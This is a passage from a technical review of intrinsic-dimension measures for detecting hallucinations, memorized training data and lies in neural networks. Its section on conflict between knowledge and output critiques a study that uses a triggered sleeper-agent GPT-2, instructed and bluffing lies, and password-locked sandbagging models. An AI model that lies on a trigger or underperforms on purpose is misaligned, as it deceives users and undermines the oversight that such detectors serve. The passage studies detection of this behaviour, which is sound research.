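The same paper also uses intrinsic dimension to choose the layer whose hidden states another detector takes as input. That detector is a small neural network trained on 9,000 labelled answers per question-answering dataset, so only the choice of layer is label-free. For each layer, the method applies the TwoNN estimator to the last-token states of many answers, which gives one dimension for the whole set instead of an LID for each answer.

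The resulting curve often has one peak in the middle layers and a higher one near the output. The proposed rule, First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID), selects the earliest peak that is not just a small bump on a longer rise. A peak is any layer with a higher dimension than its neighbours. The rule discards a peak if, over a fixed number of subsequent layers, usually seven, the dimension dips and then climbs steadily to end above the peak.

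For example, suppose the dimensions of eleven layers are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 16, 15, 14, 13, 18 and 20, and the rule looks three layers ahead. The peak of 10 at layer 2 fails because the next three values are 9, 11 and 13. The peak of 16 at layer 6 passes because the next three values fall. The rule therefore selects layer 6, even though layer 11 has the highest dimension.

The table gives the detector's average AUROC on the five question-answering datasets for different ways of choosing the layer. Curvature here is the average angle by which the path of hidden states turns from one token to the next. Validation loss is the trained detector's error on labelled answers held out from training.

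| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |

FEPoID clearly beats choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension or effective rank. Its advantage over validation loss is negligible on these datasets, and validation loss was slightly better on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model tested (0.711 against 0.706). FEPoID did better on summaries, averaging 0.771 on Mistral against 0.712 for validation loss. It takes about 10 seconds for all 32 layers, while validation loss takes about 30 seconds, but both are short compared with the time needed to generate 10,000 answers.

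On Llama, the choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Reading activations at the end of the first sentence raised the AUROC with FEPoID from 0.725 to 0.875. True and false answers became easier to separate, but the intrinsic dimension at the selected layers hardly changed. A layer's dimension therefore does not determine how much information about truth a detector can find in it.

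Wang and Cao's group suggests that the first peak marks the layer with the most abstract information about meaning, and that the later peak reflects the return of information about specific words as the model prepares its next token. To test this, they trained simple classifiers at the selected layer and the three layers on either side. Accuracy at recognizing sentences in which a random word had replaced the original was 0.825 at the selected layer and between 0.817 and 0.823 at the others. Accuracy at sorting news articles by topic differed by less than 0.001 across the seven layers. These differences are too small to give the explanation much support.

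The peak may not be a real increase in dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports an early peak in the image networks AlexNet and VGG-16, a little less than a quarter of the way through, and describes it as consistent with the kind of inflated estimate that Schulte and Rügamer found in the early layers of language models. A peak caused by the estimator could still help identify a good layer, but the reason for choosing that layer would be purely empirical and would need checking again for each new type of model.

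### Hands with six fingers

Diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, make errors that look like hallucinations, such as a hand with six fingers. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* that images with these errors have too high an LID. They suggest that the surface of images a model has learned sometimes has extra directions that real images lack, such as one along which the number of fingers varies.

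They estimate the LID from the model alone, without a reference set. They add a little noise to a finished image and have the model predict what was added. The model can predict the part of the noise that points away from the learned surface, because that part makes the result look less like an image. It cannot predict the part along the surface, which leads to another plausible image. If the noise is scaled to a variance of 1 in each direction, each direction along the surface adds 1 to the expected squared error, so the total expected error equals the number of such directions, which is the LID. This holds only for small amounts of noise, so the noise level takes the role of k.

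On 128 generated images of hands, LID separated correct images from malformed ones better than two other scores. One of these was instability, which measures how much the image changes when the starting noise changes slightly. LID's results were weaker on other images, with an AUROC of 0.57 for animal faces, 0.60 for human faces, 0.66 for digits and 0.61 for simple shapes. Instability had a higher AUROC than LID on animal faces (0.66) and a slightly higher one on digits (0.67), though LID was ahead on some other metrics.

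The researchers also chose the noise level that gave the best results on the labelled images, so these modest numbers are probably somewhat optimistic. For simple shapes, the best level was 0.37 on a scale from 0 (the finished image) to 1 (pure noise), which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the noise be small.

Sobieski and colleagues obtained better results by using the estimate to correct images during generation. Their method, Intrinsic Quenching, adjusts the last part of generation to lower the LID and skips images whose LID is already low. Two annotators who did not know which method had produced each image marked 29 percent of uncorrected hands as malformed and 9 percent of corrected ones. The rate fell from 8.2 to 4.2 percent for human faces. For animal faces it fell only from 6.9 to 5.9 percent, which could be due to chance.

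This success does not establish that surplus dimensions cause the errors. The researchers show that lowering their dimension estimate also pushes an image towards the types of image that are most probable under the model. In one test, the data were points in a plane, grouped into 25 clusters. The true dimension was two, the same as the plane's, so there were no surplus dimensions to remove. The correction still reduced the share of points far from any cluster from 20 to 9 percent. At least some of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding improbable outputs.

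The method also had difficulty with Stable Diffusion XL, a large model trained on many kinds of images. For a prompt chosen because it often produced malformed hands, the correction reduced the error rate from 77 to 53 percent in a sample of 64 images, but no single setting worked for every type of error. The researchers point out that a normal hand in front of an intricate background may have the same LID as a six-fingered hand in front of a plain one. Memorized images have the opposite problem, an LID that is too low, which also has to be compared with the normal LID for similar images.

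## Conflict between what a model knows and what it says

The conflict hypothesis predicts that a language model's token states spread across more directions when it says Sydney is the capital of Australia while still representing Canberra as the answer than when it never learned the correct answer. Nyoma tested this in *Rift* in June 2026 and found higher effective dimensionality for the lie in every matched pair. No independent replication seems to have appeared since, so support for the hypothesis depends largely on how well those experiments rule out other explanations.

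### A sleeper agent and a naive liar

A lie is false and also conflicts with what the model knows, so comparing lies with honest answers mixes up two differences. Nyoma tries to separate them with three conditions. The first two, honesty and lying, use a sleeper agent, here a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to answer simple questions correctly unless a trigger precedes them, in which case it answers wrongly. The third uses a "naive liar", a separate model fine-tuned only on the wrong answers. It makes the same false statements but supposedly has no knowledge that conflicts with them.

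The measure is residual rank with k = 8, which is the share of the summed singular values outside the eight largest. Nyoma's code uses the token states of one forward pass without centring them. The final score is the average over layers.

| Model | Honest | Triggered lie | Naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 |

The triggered lies score more than twice as high as the naive liar's identical answers, and Nyoma concludes that the difference reflects conflict rather than error. In GPT-2 medium, the naive liar has the lowest value of the three conditions, although the paper says it falls between the other two in both models.

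Residual rank can also identify which of two passes on the same question is the lie. The deceptive pass had the higher rank in all 25 pairs in each model. Another score counts the different tokens the model would favour if its intermediate states in the upper layers were converted directly into predictions. On GPT-2 small, this score separated triggered lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92 and from the naive liar's answers with an AUROC of 0.97.

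The naive liar probably does have a truth to suppress. GPT-2 learned from a large amount of web text in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a few dozen wrong answers may change what it says about a well-known capital without erasing what it learned. If the naive liar still represents the truth, it is in conflict too, and the hypothesis would predict a value well above 0.077.

### What else the trigger changes

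The trigger appears only in the prompts that produce lies. The honest condition and the naive liar use the same untriggered format, and their values are nearly the same, even though only the honest condition gives right answers. The measurements therefore fit equally well whether residual rank rose because of the conflict or because the input was different.

The residual rank could be higher simply because the input is longer. If a text has L tokens and all L singular values are equal, the eight largest make up 8/L of the total, so the residual rank is 1 − 8/L. This is 0.20 for ten tokens and 0.33 for twelve. For eight tokens or fewer, the residual rank is always zero, whatever the model is doing.

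Real singular values are far from equal, but the tail's share can still grow quickly with a few extra tokens. Suppose an untriggered prompt has ten tokens and the two singular values outside the top eight make up 7.6 percent of the total, as in the honest condition for GPT-2 small. Two more singular values of that size would raise the share to 14.1 percent, and three more would raise it to 17.1 percent. The triggered prompts scored 16.5 percent. Extra tokens need not add singular values of exactly this size, but a trigger of two or three tokens could produce most or all of the gap between the honest and triggered prompts.

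Another of Nyoma's experiments also suggests that the higher residual rank comes from the input rather than from lying. Nyoma tried to make the triggered GPT-2 small answer truthfully by adding the average difference between honest and deceptive passes to its hidden states. This raised the number of correct answers to 20 held-out questions from 7.7 to 10.0, averaged over three training runs. The triggered model therefore answered more than a third of these questions correctly even without the change. Yet in the rank comparison, which the paper also describes as using held-out questions, the triggered pass had the higher rank every time. If the questions were the same, the trigger raised residual rank even when no lie followed. It is unclear whether they were the same, because the paper lists 20 held-out facts and 25 training facts but reports results for 25 pairs.

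### Lies told on instruction

Nyoma then tested three models without fine-tuning them, giving each a roleplay instruction that the true answer is wrong in this story and that the model should stay in character. The analysis kept only facts that the model stated correctly when asked plainly but misstated under the instruction. In the table, hallucinations are wrong answers to questions the model could not answer.

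| Model | Honest | Instructed lie | Hallucination | Lie higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | – | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 | 40 of 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 | 34 of 34 |

In Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), every lie scored higher than every honest answer and every hallucination. The paper gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the difference between lies and honest answers. This is the probability that 34 fair coins all land heads, so the difference had the same direction in every pair. The p-value doesn't show what caused the difference, because every lie followed a roleplay instruction and no honest answer did. An effect of the instruction's length or wording would give the same p-value.

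Pairing the facts removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it leaves this difference in the prompts. Nyoma tried to turn honest answers into lies by taking the average difference between Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states for lies and for honest answers, then adding it while the model was answering honestly. None of the eight answers became a plausible falsehood. Instead, the model produced incoherent text in the style of fiction, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. Subtracting the average difference while the model was lying never restored the truth. The average difference seems to contain a good deal of the fictional framing, although this experiment did not measure residual rank.

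### The bluffing game

In the experiments so far, the training data or the prompt told the model what to deny. To avoid this, Nyoma set up a game in which the model knows the answer but wins only if the user comes to believe something false, so it has to invent the false answer itself. The control prompt used the same fact but asked the model to help a teammate. Of 35 facts, Nyoma kept only those that the model knew and chose to lie about, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Phi-3-mini. The lie had the higher residual rank for every one of these facts, and the AUROC was 1.0 for both models.

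This result is the best evidence in the paper. Nyoma describes the two prompts as nearly equal in length, so length probably can't explain the result. But one prompt describes deceiving an opponent and the other describes helping a partner, and the hidden states for those instructions are included in the same matrix as all the others.

The facts left out of the analysis could help with this problem. The model presumably did not know some of them, but it may have known others and answered truthfully despite the instruction to bluff. If residual rank was as high for these truthful answers as for the lies, the instruction would be responsible. If it was clearly lower, the instruction could not explain the difference, though the facts themselves might.

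A further version of the instructions also told the model to make its lie sound natural so that the user would not suspect anything. Residual rank rose again, to 0.329 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.371 in Phi-3-mini, and the lies remained perfectly separable from truthful answers. Nyoma notes that this prompt is longer and does not claim that concealment caused the rise. Asking the models to hide a lie did not lower residual rank, but they were not trying to evade this particular measure and had not been trained to do so.

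Even a clean result would leave open whether the signal has to do with deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that assigning an objective to a character in the prompt does not make it the model's objective. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. The same applies to the roleplay and the game. Shkolnikov proposes checking whether a model favours a falsehood more when misleading the listener brings an advantage. Nyoma tried to elicit lies through social pressure alone, but Qwen gave in on only 1 of 27 facts it knew, too few to study.

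### Padding honest prompts with "Note:"

Nyoma tested the length explanation on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 20 geographical facts, adding copies of "Note:" to the start of each honest prompt until it had as many tokens as the prompt for the lie. The padding raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, while the lies averaged 0.238. The lie was still higher for all 20 facts, with an AUROC of 1.0. Padding closed about a quarter of the original gap, and Nyoma attributes the rest to deception.

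The conclusion depends on whether "Note:" affects the spectrum as much as the same number of ordinary tokens would. It may not, because repeated filler can lower a matrix's residual rank even while making the matrix longer. For example, 20 mutually perpendicular token states of equal norm have a residual rank of 0.60. Adding ten more states in ten new directions raises it to 0.73. Adding ten identical copies of one new state instead lowers it to 0.56, because the copies add only one singular value, which is large enough to be in the top eight. If the copies also have ten times the norm of the other states, residual rank falls to 0.25.

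Language models tend to give repeated tokens similar hidden states. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that as a token repeats, the hidden state of its last copy approaches the one the token would have on its own. In Llama-2, these states also develop unusually large norms, because the first attention layer fails to distinguish the copies from the first token of a text, which the model marks with very large activations. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that if a text consists of a single repeated token, models with rotary position encoding, which marks positions only inside the attention calculation, give every copy the same hidden state. GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for each position, does not. Qwen models use rotary encoding, and *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found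 that in Qwen3-4B the norm and variance of the hidden states for repeated tokens were nearly the same at every position.

The padding in *Rift* is a milder case because "Note:" probably takes two tokens, which alternate, and it is repeated far fewer times than the hundreds of repetitions in Yona and colleagues' demonstrations. In a related experiment with the same model, honest prompts averaged 42.8 tokens and lies 72.9, so the padding there was about 30 tokens. The padded prompts in the residual-rank test also scored higher than the unpadded ones, so the copies did not lower the value overall. But they may well have raised it less than 30 tokens of varied text would have. The test rules out the number of rows as the whole explanation, but the variety of the added text is still a possible explanation.

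The filler is not neutral for every model either. Nyoma also trained supervised probes to detect lies and tested them on other models. Padding reduced the AUROC of a probe trained on Qwen and tested on Phi-3 from 0.96 to nearly zero. It moved Phi-3's hidden states so much that Nyoma could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the filler itself. The length-matched test of residual rank used only Qwen2.5-1.5B, so there is no length control for Phi-3, which had the largest gap between lies and honest answers.

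### Uncertainty and the need for a matched pair

Residual rank is also higher for answers that are wrong but not lies. In an unpaired comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinations averaged 0.208 and honest answers 0.176. Nyoma acknowledges that the measure partly tracks uncertainty in this model, but argues that the problem weakens as models become more capable, since lies score clearly above hallucinations in the other two models.

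The numbers support a narrower claim, that lies were easier to tell from hallucinations because the lies' own scores were higher. Hallucinations scored 18 percent above honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 15 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and 69 percent in Phi-3-mini. The effect of uncertainty, or of whatever else distinguishes the harder questions, did not shrink. If the hallucinations came from plain questions, without the roleplay instruction, that instruction may also explain part of the difference between lies and hallucinations.

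Nyoma compares two passes for the same fact, which keeps the difficulty equal. A user checking a single answer has no second pass known to be honest, so they would need a threshold, and the averages for honest answers alone range from 0.117 to 0.198 across the three models. The method is label-free in that it does not require knowing which pass is the lie, but it assumes that exactly one of them is. In these experiments, anyone could have identified the lie by reading the two prompts.

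### Conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge

Researchers have studied a closely related situation called knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds. The prompt may contradict what the model learned in training, parts of the prompt may contradict each other, or the model's knowledge may be inconsistent, so that its answer changes when the wording does. The roleplay instruction in *Rift* creates the first kind of conflict, and the sleeper agent resembles the third.

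Such conflicts can be detected in hidden states. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, gave Llama3-8B questions together with evidence that either supported or contradicted the answer it gave from memory. A supervised probe on the last token's hidden state distinguished the two cases with 90 percent accuracy around layer 14. In the early layers it did no better than chance, which suggests that it was not relying on an obvious difference in the text. The probes for lies in *Rift*, by contrast, had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer, as one would expect if the prompt's wording were enough to identify the lies.

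The nearest evidence suggests that conflict lowers dimension rather than raising it. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) paired questions with either a true context or a false one. The false contexts came from changing a term, for example to say that an equation shows the equality of 9 expressions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the conflict lowered effective rank by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a p-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Models with up to 70 billion parameters showed a change in the same direction.

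However, Jin and colleagues apply the effective rank formula to the squared coordinates of the last token's final-layer hidden state, rather than to the spectrum of an activation matrix, and divide the result by the number of coordinates. This measures how evenly one vector spreads over its coordinates. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.25 and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 1, although both have a matrix rank of one. A conflict could concentrate each token's vector on fewer coordinates while making different tokens' vectors less alike, so both results could be correct. The decrease is still evidence against any general rule that conflict makes hidden states more complex.

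Effective rank also seems to respond mainly to how unusual the input is, and may have little to do with conflict. Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the colour of the inside of a mango after different kinds of context. The effective rank was 0.672 after a true sentence about bananas, 0.676 after a true sentence about Canada and 0.668 after a false sentence about bananas. It fell to 0.599 after a single random word, such as "Promotion", so a word that contradicts nothing had a much larger effect than a false statement. Harder mathematics problems and longer contexts also lowered the effective rank.

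Zhao and colleagues gave Llama3-8B questions with evidence that contradicted its memory. From about layer 20 to layer 30, activation was more concentrated on a few coordinates when the model followed the evidence than when it followed its memory. Both groups involved a conflict, so the difference reflects which source the model used. An instructed lie also involves following the prompt against memory, so its effect on hidden states could come from that choice, even without continuing competition between two answers.

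Two other geometric studies come closer to deception, but neither measures residual rank. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) included models that deliberately underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They compared clouds of last-token states from many inputs and reported that adversarial conditions give a structurally simpler cloud, with fewer but larger loops. Here too, the two sets of prompts differ, because only one contains the password.

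*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) controlled the wording more closely, matching vocabulary across prompts that ranged from honest to malicious. Its measure added up how far the hidden states moved and how sharply they turned as they passed through two small models. This total varied with how openly the model answered. For one type of prompt, the difference became significant only after Manson dropped the answers on which three language-model judges disagreed, which moved the p-value from 0.555 to 0.048. A value that close to 0.05 is weak evidence when the study covers several prompt types and two models.

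### Which control would settle it

For GPT-2, the simplest missing measurement is the naive liar's residual rank on prompts that contain the trigger. A value near 0.165 would show that the input explains the gap. A value near 0.077 would support the conflict hypothesis, but the naive liar would not have learned what the trigger signals, because its training did not include any prompts with it. Sleeper agents do learn this, and Anthropic found that whether a prompt will set off the bad behaviour stands out strongly in their activations.

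A better control would be a model trained to respond to the same trigger by giving the correct answer in a different form, such as capital letters. The trigger would have the same length and would still change the model's behaviour, but the model would not have to suppress the truth. Conflict would be a much more convincing explanation if residual rank rose in the sleeper agent but stayed low in this model.

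Experiments on instructed lies should compare prompts that differ only in whether they contradict what the model knows. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses a similar design to study flattery, putting correct and incorrect opinions in the same template. In the roleplay experiment, one prompt could state that the capital of France is Lyon in this story, and the other that it is Paris, with the instruction, length and fictional setting kept the same.

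The same template could name a capital for an invented country, about which the model has no stored answer. This would separate conflict from the repetition of a fictional claim. Measuring only the answer's tokens would further reduce the prompt's influence, but a city's name rarely has more than eight tokens, so the answers would have to be longer or k smaller. If residual rank were higher for Lyon than for both Paris and the invented capital, across many facts and with the names exchanged between prompts, length and wording would be unlikely to explain the difference.

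## Low dimension as a sign of memorized training data

An image generator can produce few variations on a training photograph it has memorized, so the local intrinsic dimension (LID) of its outputs should be low near that photograph. Ross and colleagues call this the manifold memorization hypothesis, where a manifold is a surface that can curve and have any number of dimensions. Nearly all the evidence for the hypothesis comes from image generators.

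### Collapsed models and simple data

The hypothesis compares the LID of the surface the model has learned with the LID of the surface on which real images lie, both measured at the same image. Suppose real images similar to a certain portrait can vary in 20 independent ways, but the model's versions vary in only three. The model has overfit to the portrait, and Ross's group calls this overfitting-driven memorization. If the real images also vary in only three ways, the model has learned the data correctly but will still produce near-copies, which the group calls data-driven memorization.

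For example, the prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" names one print, so a model that returns the print has made no statistical error. A company may still not want its product to reproduce specific artworks. Better generalization would not prevent this, and comparing the model's fit on training and test data would not reveal it. The same is true of duplicates. Ross and colleagues prove that exact duplicates occur in independently drawn data only at points where the data's own LID is zero, so the remedy is to remove them from the training set. They also prove that adding a prompt cannot raise the data's LID, because a prompt is a further constraint, which fits earlier findings that very specific prompts tend to produce copies.

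In *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, Kim and Lee (2026) object to counting simple data as memorized. If a prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels will hardly vary in any good model. Their method measures how sharply the log-probability of an image falls when each pixel changes, then subtracts the same quantity for a less closely fitted model, such as the same generator without the prompt. The difference should reflect only overfitting.

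They also point out that LID does not show which parts of an image can vary. A 64 × 64 image with 64 free directions might vary in pose and lighting throughout, or it might match a training image everywhere except in one 8 × 8 patch, where every pixel can vary. Only the second image is close to a copy, though both have the same LID. On Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, their method located copied regions better than an earlier method based on attention.

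### From noise to a dimension

A diffusion model's prediction of the noise in an image also gives the score, the direction in which the probability of a slightly noisy image rises fastest. Close to the learned surface, the score points straight back towards it. If the surface were a flat sheet of paper in a room, the scores around it would all be perpendicular to the sheet. They would span one dimension, and subtracting that from the room's three dimensions leaves two, the dimension of the sheet.

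The normal bundle method applies this to images. It adds a little noise to an image many times, stacks the scores in a matrix and subtracts its rank from the number of coordinates, d. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, and Ross's group uses four noisy copies per coordinate, so each image needs more than 12,000 copies.

A faster estimator, FLIPD, needs only the score s and its rate of change at a single point:

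LID ≈ d + σ²(tr ∇s + ‖s‖²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and tr ∇s is the sum of the rates at which each component of the score changes along its own coordinate. On the surface itself, the score is close to zero, so the last term is small. The score barely changes along the surface, but moving off the surface makes it point back, with a slope of −1/σ². Each off-surface direction therefore subtracts 1 from d, which leaves the LID.

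Because the sum covers thousands of directions, small errors add up. If d is 3,072 and the true LID is 30, an average error of 2 percent in each off-surface direction shifts the estimate by about 61, enough to make it negative. Ross and colleagues got some negative values for Stable Diffusion, and they rely only on how FLIPD ranks images.

These calculations describe the learned output distribution, specifically how many ways an image could change and remain plausible under the model. None of them uses the network's hidden states. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) does examine the network's activations, and reports that they are "spiky", with high variance, for memorized images and more balanced for other images. But like Jin and colleagues' version of effective rank, this describes a single vector, not the dimension of a set of vectors.

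### Smaller training sets

If memorization removes directions of variation, models trained on fewer images should have lower dimensions. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Losing dimensions* with five image datasets, including handwritten digits, faces and churches. For each dataset, they compared diffusion models trained on 38 subsets of different sizes, from two images to the full set. The estimated dimension was stable for sets of around 10,000 images or more, declined smoothly as the sets shrank from about 10,000 to 1,000, and approached zero for smaller sets. They conclude that memorization is gradual, with a stage between generalization and exact copying. At this stage, generated images often looked foggy and pale, though faces did not.

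Counterintuitively, the directions with the most variance can disappear first. In an artificial dataset, the points had 30 coordinates but varied in only seven directions, two with large variance and five with smaller variance. For a network trained on too few points, the estimated dimension first reached seven as the noise decreased, then fell to five as the two high-variance directions disappeared. This is probably because a limited number of points leaves wider gaps along the high-variance directions, so the model separates individual points there first. Large-scale features would then become fixed before fine details, which resembles the partial copies with a fixed layout and variable texture.

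The experiment has two limitations. Achilli's group measured the dimension only around the point where all coordinates are zero, not around generated or memorized images. They also trained for the same number of steps on every subset of a dataset. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of animals and vehicles, they used 500,000 steps of 128 images, so each image appeared about 1,300 times with the full set but 64,000 times with a set of 1,000. The loss of dimensions may therefore be due to repetition as much as to having fewer images.

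### Copies and plain pictures

Ross and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, selected those most similar to a training image and labelled them by hand as exact copies, partial copies or neither. In both models, memorized images generally had a lower local intrinsic dimension than images that were not memorized. Exact copies came from training images around which the data also had a low dimension, as in data-driven memorization. Partial copies came from training images around which the data had an ordinary dimension, which suggests overfitting.

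However, some of the lowest values belonged to images that had plain backgrounds and little texture but were not copies. A simple image has fewer details that can change, so its LID is low even in a model that has memorized nothing. Simple images are also more likely to be memorized, so a detector that measured only simplicity would score above chance on a test like this one. Ross's group divided each LID by the size of the image's compressed PNG file, a rough measure of complexity, and this slightly improved the separation between copies and other images.

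Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, matched the two groups on image complexity before comparing them. Osada generated 200,000 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and identified 126 copies by hand from the most suspicious candidates. The comparison group contained only images whose PNG length, a measure of complexity, was within 249 bytes of the average for the copies, so the two groups overlapped in complexity. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) still separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9987.

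The test used a new estimator, LHSD, which counts the directions in which the score barely changes and ignores how fast it changes in the others, so small errors don't accumulate. On artificial data with 3,072 coordinates, lying on curved surfaces of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, LHSD's average error was about 5 dimensions and FLIPD's was 1,241. Osada did not run the older estimators on the matched images, so it is unclear how much of the near-perfect result depends on LHSD.

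The result is strong evidence that low LID reflects more than simplicity, at least as measured by PNG length, but weaker evidence that the method would work as a filter. The 126 copies are about one in 1,600 of the generated images, so a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the others would produce about 200 false alarms. If many of the copies reproduce the same few training images, the test also covers fewer than 126 independent cases.

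Older estimators did less well in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026), which used models trained on 4,096 photographs of faces. The table gives the AUROC for detecting memorized images with two kinds of generator. One is rectified flow, a method related to diffusion that learns a velocity for moving from noise to an image.

| Method | Diffusion | Rectified flow |
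|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.845 | 0.720 |
| Normal bundle | 0.902 | 0.760 |
| Magnitude of the score | 0.860 | 0.783 |
| Jacobian effective rank | 0.956 | 0.870 |

The magnitude of the score, which involves no estimate of dimension, beat FLIPD on both models and the normal bundle method on one. The best of the four was Jacobian effective rank, introduced in the same paper, for which a high value indicates memorization. This is consistent with a low LID because the Jacobian records how the predicted noise changes when the noisy image changes. In a space of ten coordinates, an image with four free directions has about six sizeable singular values, one for each direction in which changing the image substantially changes the predicted noise. An exact copy has no free directions, so all ten are sizeable. The relationship also depends on timing, because one singular value dominates midway through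 generation, more strongly for memorized images, and the rank recovers only near the end.

For Stable Diffusion, Ross and colleagues compared 86 training images known to be memorized with 4,251 others. The memorized images had lower LIDs. Their simplicity does not seem to be the reason, because 251 game drawings were even simpler and had consistently higher LIDs. A score based on how much the caption changes the model's prediction appeared to separate the groups best, but unlike LID, it requires the caption.

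They also used FLIPD to find the words in a prompt that contributed most to copying, and had GPT-4 replace them. This reduced copying about as much as choosing the words with the caption-based score. Adjusting the prompt directly to raise the LID worked less well because it often filled the images with chaotic texture. A higher LID can therefore come from visual clutter as well as meaningful variety.

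### Texts that language models memorize

Ross's group acknowledges that the manifold hypothesis does not apply directly to text, because text consists of separate tokens and cannot vary continuously. In *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, Arnold (2025) instead asked whether the dimension of a passage predicts how likely a language model is to memorize it.

Arnold tested GPT-Neo models of about 0.1, 1.3, 2.7 and 6 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from their training data. All passages were 150 tokens long, so differences in length could not affect the results. A passage counted as memorized if the model, given its beginning, continued it word for word. To estimate each passage's dimension, Arnold ran it through BERT, a separate language model, and applied the TwoNN estimator to the resulting token vectors. For example, a website's privacy policy had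 a dimension of 2.08, and a description of lakeside towns and hippos had 9.07.

The relationship depended on how many exact copies of the passage the training data contained:

| Copies in the training data | Relationship between dimension and memorization |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Models of all sizes memorized low-dimensional passages more often |
| 10 to 99 | Same but weaker in large models; slightly reversed in small ones |
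| 100 to 999 | Almost none |

With enough repetition, the models memorized passages of any dimension. Arnold shows these trends as curves and gives no numerical effect sizes. For each curve, Arnold divides the passages into 25 groups by dimension, so each point is an average over at most 40 passages. It is therefore hard to judge how large the effect is, or whether the slight reversal in small models is real.

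The privacy policy suggests another explanation. Such policies reuse stock paragraphs with small changes. Arnold controlled for exact duplicates but not for near-duplicates, which account for most memorized text in large collections. A model may thus have been trained on hundreds of slightly different versions of a "rare" low-dimensional passage. It may also complete a standard clause correctly because the wording is predictable, without having stored that particular document. Viswanathan and colleagues found that a prompt's dimension is strongly correlated with how improbable its tokens are, which makes this more plausible.

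Even if the effect is real, it concerns which texts are at risk of being memorized. The dimension comes from BERT, so it is the same whether or not GPT-Neo has seen the passage, and it cannot show that GPT-Neo is recalling the passage when generating it. Testing for recall would require GPT-Neo's own hidden states, preferably for the same passage in two copies of the model, only one of them trained on it. A lower dimension in the copy trained on the passage would be evidence of recall, because differences in text or length could not explain it.

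### Image classifiers with shuffled labels

An older experiment suggests that memorization need not lower the dimension of hidden states. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on photographs whose labels had been shuffled, so that a cat might be labeled a truck. Because nothing in a photograph then indicates its label, a classifier can fit the training set only by memorizing it.

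In ordinary image classifiers, the intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and fell towards the output, and its value in the last hidden layer predicted accuracy on new images. Networks trained on shuffled labels showed neither pattern. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the networks able to generalize are those that compress their data onto low-dimensional, possibly curved surfaces. Low dimension is associated with generalization in these classifiers but with copying in image generators.

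The two findings are compatible because they concern different sets of points. The LID of a generator describes how far its output can vary around one image, whereas Ansuini's group measured how the hidden states of many images are arranged. An ordinary classifier can discard most of what distinguishes one cat from another, but a classifier that has to label one cat a truck and another a dog must keep them apart, which may take more dimensions.

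## Sequence length, prompt format and other confounds

Length alone changes the effective dimension of an activation matrix, so a detector can appear to work merely because wrong answers are longer than correct ones. Arnold compared only 150-token passages, and Yang and Song used only 64-token prompts in their main experiment. Most hallucination studies use answers of whatever length the model produced.

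### Twenty random vectors and forty

Suppose each of a text's n hidden states consists of d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the states contain no information about the text. The participation ratio does not depend on scale, so the squared singular values can be used as the eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of all the squared entries, which is nd on average. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself. A random vector's dot product with itself has an average square of d² + 2d, and there are n of these. Two different vectors have an average squared dot product of d, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. The total is n(d² + 2d) + n(n − 1)d, which simplifies to nd(n + d + 1). The participation ratio is therefore approximately:

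PR ≈ (nd)² / [nd(n + d + 1)] = nd / (n + d + 1)

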